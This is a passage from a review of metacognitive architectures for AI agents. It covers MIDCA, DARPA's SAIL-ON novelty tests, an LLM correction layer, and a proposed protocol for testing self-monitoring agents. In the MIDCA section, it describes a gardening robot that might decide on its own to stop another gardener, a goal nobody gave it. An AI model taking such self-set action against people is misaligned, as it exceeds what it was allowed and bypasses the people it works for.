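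### Limits of the period and limits of the idea

The technology of the time was partly what held these systems back. Designers wrote expectations by hand because they had no practical way to learn them from camera images. World models for robots now learn them that way. A language-model agent's transcript also now supplies much of the episodic memory that Cox and colleagues wanted.

Researchers kept test worlds small partly to save resources. Alonso, Arnold and Havasi (2010) complained in *Envisioning a Robust, Scalable Metacognitive Architecture Built on Dimensionality Reduction* that metacognitive architectures took too many resources to explore by repeated trial. They concluded that "hand-crafted metareasoners are out" and proposed using statistical methods that summarise large amounts of data in fewer variables. They presented the paper at a 2010 workshop where members of the Maryland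 group also presented. They were at MIT and had no stake in the Maryland group's loop, and their objection applies directly to its hand-built networks of concepts.

The group's ambitions were far larger than its test worlds. In a paper in *2013 Annual Conference on Advances in Cognitive Systems* (Josyula, Robertson and Cox, 2013), Perlis and others imagine a robot called Robbie. Someone asks Robbie at 11:30 to fetch a book from room 128 before noon. She loses time in a cluttered corridor, then takes a longer route. The door she reaches is marked 123, but the doors on either side are marked 127 and 129, so she works out that part of an 8 has worn away. She can't turn the doorknob and goes back for a key. At 11:55 she finds that the book isn't in its place, realises that a search would take too long, and returns to say so.

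The loop's general responses appear throughout this story: check the data, try another way, ask for help, give up. But "check the data" doesn't specify reading the numbers on the neighbouring doors, which Robbie can only work out with the knowledge that people usually number rooms in order. The general monitor can decide that a check is needed, but the host has to supply the knowledge of what to check. The hosts of 2013 mostly lacked that knowledge. A language model has a great deal of it, so this part of the idea may have needed only a better host.

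Other limits are inherent in the idea. A learned agent may have many possible repairs available, but it has no information about how much an interruption matters to its owner or which losses the owner would accept, so somebody still has to specify both. Improving the host also doesn't make a category such as "model error" any less abstract than it was for the tank.

No other group appears to have repeated the grid-world experiment or connected the general module to its own host system. Nolte and colleagues find a similar pattern across the field, where designers of metacognitive architectures often take their ideas directly from human psychology and ignore earlier architectures, "repeatedly reinventing the wheel". Later learners that detect changed rewards, such as MORPHIN and DARLING, independently support the general idea of detecting and responding to change, but they don't test the loop's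 method of diagnosis.

Some independent evidence on diagnosis comes from Georgia Tech. *Meta-Reasoning for Predictive Error Correction*, which extends earlier work by Jones and Goel, describes a classifier that reaches its prediction through a hierarchy of intermediate concepts. The system can check some of these concepts against what it perceives. For example, a program might predict that a town will grow because it has enough food and housing. If the town shrinks, the program can check the food and the housing separately and repair whichever concept was wrong.

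The work includes a proof that the diagnostic procedure is optimal and that learning converges under certain conditions. An experiment shows that diagnosis gets gradually worse, without collapsing, when some concepts have no check. This supports the Maryland group's advice to attach expectations to single components as well as to the whole agent, but not a universal list of failures, because the checks are specific to the classifier's concepts.

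### MIDCA and agents that set new goals

Cox and colleagues concluded in 2011 that adding the missing parts to the loop would not be enough, and outlined a new architecture called MIDCA (the metacognitive integrated dual-cycle architecture). It has one cycle for dealing with the world and another for the agent's own thinking. In the first, the agent perceives, interprets what it perceives, evaluates its goals, commits to one, plans and acts. The second has the same six steps, but in it the agent observes a record of the first cycle and acts by changing that cycle.

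The design also changes how an agent can respond to an anomaly. The original loop mostly repairs the host so it can continue its task. In goal-driven autonomy, which MIDCA shares with several other systems, the agent explains the anomaly and may then adopt a new goal. If a gardening robot finds its native plants dying and sees another gardener spraying them, it can decide to stop the gardener, although nobody gave it that goal. An agent can also lower its aims, like a chess player who gives up on winning and plays for a draw. In *MIDCA*, Cox, Alavi and colleagues describe a version that generates goals in surprising situations and report experiments with its method.

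The second cycle took longer to implement. Ten years after the outline, Cox, Mohammad and colleagues (2021) presented what they call their "first fully complete implementation of the metacognitive cycle" in *Computational Metacognition*. Their agent's record alternates between mental states and mental actions. A mental state has seven entries: the current goal, the list of pending goals, the current plan, the agent's model of the world, any discrepancies, any explanations, and the last action.

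An expectation about thinking has three parts: what should be in memory before a mental action, the action itself, and what should be in memory afterwards. For example, there should be a goal before planning and a plan after it. If planning ends without a plan, the agent's reasoning has gone wrong, whatever is happening in the world. The same expectation applies to a planner for gardens, warehouses or spacecraft. It is probably the closest the programme came to an expectation that designers don't have to rewrite for each host system.

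Cox and colleagues illustrate the cycle with the gardening agent, which sprays an invasive plant with herbicide and finds that a native plant beside it has died. The agent tries to explain the death but fails because its knowledge doesn't include the fact that the spray spreads. This failure violates the expectation that an explanation would follow, so the second cycle detects an anomaly. It retrieves a stored pattern for such failures, which produces a goal to learn what the agent's knowledge of spraying lacks. Cox and colleagues report that this kind of metacognition improved the agent's performance in a simple plant-protection task.

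However, the method can't detect a wrong explanation, because the expectation requires only that the agent produce one. If the agent had mistakenly blamed another gardener, the second cycle would not have detected a problem. The agent could also recover only because its library contained a suitable pattern, and this dependence on stored patterns was the main weakness of Meta-AQUA.

MIDCA also loses some of the loop's simplicity and speed, which Anderson and Perlis had insisted on for self-monitoring. It runs a whole metacognitive cycle after each of the six phases of ordinary thinking, even though many of these cycles lead to no action. Cox and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that metacognition has "significant overhead" and doesn't always help.

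### Unannounced changes in SAIL-ON

In 2019, DARPA began a much larger test of how agents respond to the unexpected, a research programme called SAIL-ON. According to ASDNews' *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019), its manager, Ted Senator, said an agent should recognise that the world has changed, characterise the change, adapt its response, and update its model of the world. The first three steps are very close to note, assess and guide, though the announcement doesn't mention that loop.

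DARPA (2019) asked researchers to define and measure types and degrees of novelty, and to write software that generates situations at different levels of novelty. It also asked for agents that could handle novelty in more than one domain. These requests addressed the main weakness of the grid-world study, in which the same people designed the monitors and the changes.

In SAIL-ON's evaluations, each trial was a series of games or similar episodes. The agent kept nothing it had learned in previous trials. In some trials the world changed partway through, and nobody told the agent. It had to report the change as soon as it detected it and keep performing its task as well as it could.

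The evaluators scored detecting a change and adapting to it separately. One DARPA SAIL-ON measure is the percentage of trials in which the agent reports a change before there has been one. Another is how well the agent performs in reacting to the change. An agent can have either ability without the other. An ordinary Q-learner eventually adapts without detecting anything. A perfect detector whose output is never used catches every change, but the agent doesn't adapt. A single score for performance after the change would make the Q-learner look like a successful detector and the actual detector look like a complete failure.

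The measure of false alarms is strict because a trial with one false alarm counts the same as a trial with ten. If there are 40 games before the change and an agent has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in each, it will get through all 40 without one in 0.99⁴⁰, or 67 per cent, of trials, so a third of its trials will count against it. An error rate that looks negligible for one game can be a serious problem for an agent that runs all day.

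This measure counts a report as a false alarm only if it comes before a change, so it misses reports of real but irrelevant changes, such as a new colour for the walls. For an agent at work, those reports are also false alarms, and acting on them may do harm.

OpenMIND, from the US research company SIFT, was among the agents tested. It can revise its model of the world while it plans and acts. According to a project summary on Inknowvation, a site that tracks research grants to small companies, it met SAIL-ON's targets for both detection and adaptation in three domains. This is stronger evidence for generality than the Maryland group had, because other people set the targets and the changes came without warning. But the summary is SIFT's own account, and meeting a target doesn't show how far the agent fell short of one that knew about the change. Three domains are also too few to show that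 an approach works with "almost any host".

### Metacognitive layers for language models

Some researchers now combine a metacognitive layer with a language model. *A Metacognitive Architecture for Correcting LLM Errors in AI Agents* describes one for SAMI, an agent that Georgia Tech has used to help students in its online computer science master's programme make social connections. SAMI uses a language model to interpret what students write about themselves, and the model's output sometimes contains misinterpretations or made-up details. Students often asked for corrections because of these errors or because their circumstances had changed.

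SAMI's metacognitive layer has an explicit model of the agent's tasks, the methods it uses for each and the knowledge those methods require. When a student asks for a correction, the layer identifies the task that needs revising, updates the knowledge base and tells the student what it has done. For example, if SAMI has recorded that a student lives in Paris, France, when she lives in Paris, Texas, the layer could trace the mistake to the task that extracts locations and correct the entry without changing the rest of her profile.

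This is the explicit self-model that Cox and colleagues found missing in 2011, now in an agent that people use. SAMI ran for ten semesters and had more than 11,000 users, which shows that the need for corrections is real and that such an agent can operate at scale. Those numbers don't measure how often the layer identifies the right task, or whether it works better than a form where students could edit their own details.

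SAMI also relies on its users to detect anomalies. The layer runs only after a student notices and reports a mistake, so it performs the second and third steps of the loop but not the first. This is sensible for facts about a student's life, which only the student can verify, but it would not help an agent working alone overnight.

Nolte and colleagues found 36 architectures that keep memories of their own internal processes. Their review counted only records that place the system's states in time, which excluded a feeling of confidence with no date attached. Some of the architectures store symbolic traces of events, much as MIDCA does, and others store numbers such as a level of arousal. They use these records to set learning goals, save computation on familiar problems, escape from repeated cycles and work out which part of the system was at fault.

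In one example from the review, a household robot plans to dry laundry outdoors because the forecast is good, and then the forecast changes. If the robot has a record of which decisions it based on the forecast, it can change those and leave its other plans alone. A language-model agent's transcript contains the forecast and the decisions in order, but it doesn't reliably record which decision depended on which fact. A developer could have the agent record those dependencies whenever it makes a plan.

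Nolte and colleagues also found that the field still has no shared standards or benchmarks for evaluating these architectures. Each system has its own task and measure of success, so readers can't tell whether a more elaborate record produces a better agent.

### A test for agents that monitor themselves

The gaps in this record suggest how to design a good test. The protocol below is for a learned agent that monitors itself in any way, such as a language model that repairs software or manages orders.

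A separate team should design the changes after the developers have finalized the agent and its thresholds, as in a fair test of the failure list. Some changes should produce no error message, some should make the task easier, and some should not affect the task.

Tests of a monitor should include runs in which nothing changes, because only these can reveal whether it intervenes while the host is working properly, which Schmill and colleagues suggest may do harm. A monitor with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm per run has a 4.6 per cent chance of raising none in 60 such runs, so a clean record over 60 runs supports a false-alarm rate below about 5 per cent. Supporting a rate below 1 per cent would take about 300 runs without a false alarm.

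A fair baseline has the same resources as the monitored agent. If the monitored agent uses 130,000 tokens on a task and the plain agent uses 100,000, the monitor may have helped only by allowing more computation. The plain agent should have another 30,000 tokens to spend on longer reasoning or a second attempt. A second baseline should have the same responses as the monitored agent, triggered equally often but at random times. If this baseline does as well as the monitored agent, the responses produce the benefit and the detector adds nothing. The grid-world study lacked this comparison, so it can't rule out that extra exploration at any time would have helped.

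Researchers should score noting, diagnosing and recovering separately. For noting, they should report the share of changes the agent detects, how long detection takes, and how many false alarms it raises, both in runs without a change and before the change in other runs. For diagnosis, they should tell the agent that something has changed and ask for the cause, so that missed alarms don't affect the score. They should also compare its answers with a rule that always gives the most common cause, since that rule can score well when one cause accounts for most failures. For recovery, they should also give the agent the correct diagnosis and test whether it can act on it.

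Scoring detection, diagnosis and repair separately helps developers see which to improve. Suppose an agent detects 80 per cent of changes, correctly diagnoses half of those, and repairs three quarters of the ones it diagnoses. If it can't recover without a correct diagnosis, it recovers from 30 per cent of all changes (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75). Perfect detection would raise this only to 37.5 per cent, while perfect diagnosis would raise it to 60 per cent.

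**Measure recovery against an agent that knows.** Researchers can run the same tasks with an agent to which they have described the change in full. Recovery is then

(monitored − plain) / (informed − plain)

where each term is an agent's performance after the change. If the plain agent completes 40 per cent of its tasks, the monitored agent 60 and the informed agent 80, then the monitor has achieved half of what was possible. If the informed agent does no better than the plain one, knowing about the change was of no use, and any interruption to deal with it counts as a false alarm. This also settles how to treat changes for the better. They matter if an informed agent could benefit from them, even when the plain agent's performance hasn't dropped.

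Language models give different answers on different attempts, so researchers should run each task several times and report how widely the results vary. To support a claim of generality, they should then move the same monitor to a kind of agent its developers didn't have in mind, for example from a programming agent to a warehouse robot. They should record how many hours the move took and which expectations, actions and costs somebody had to write by hand.
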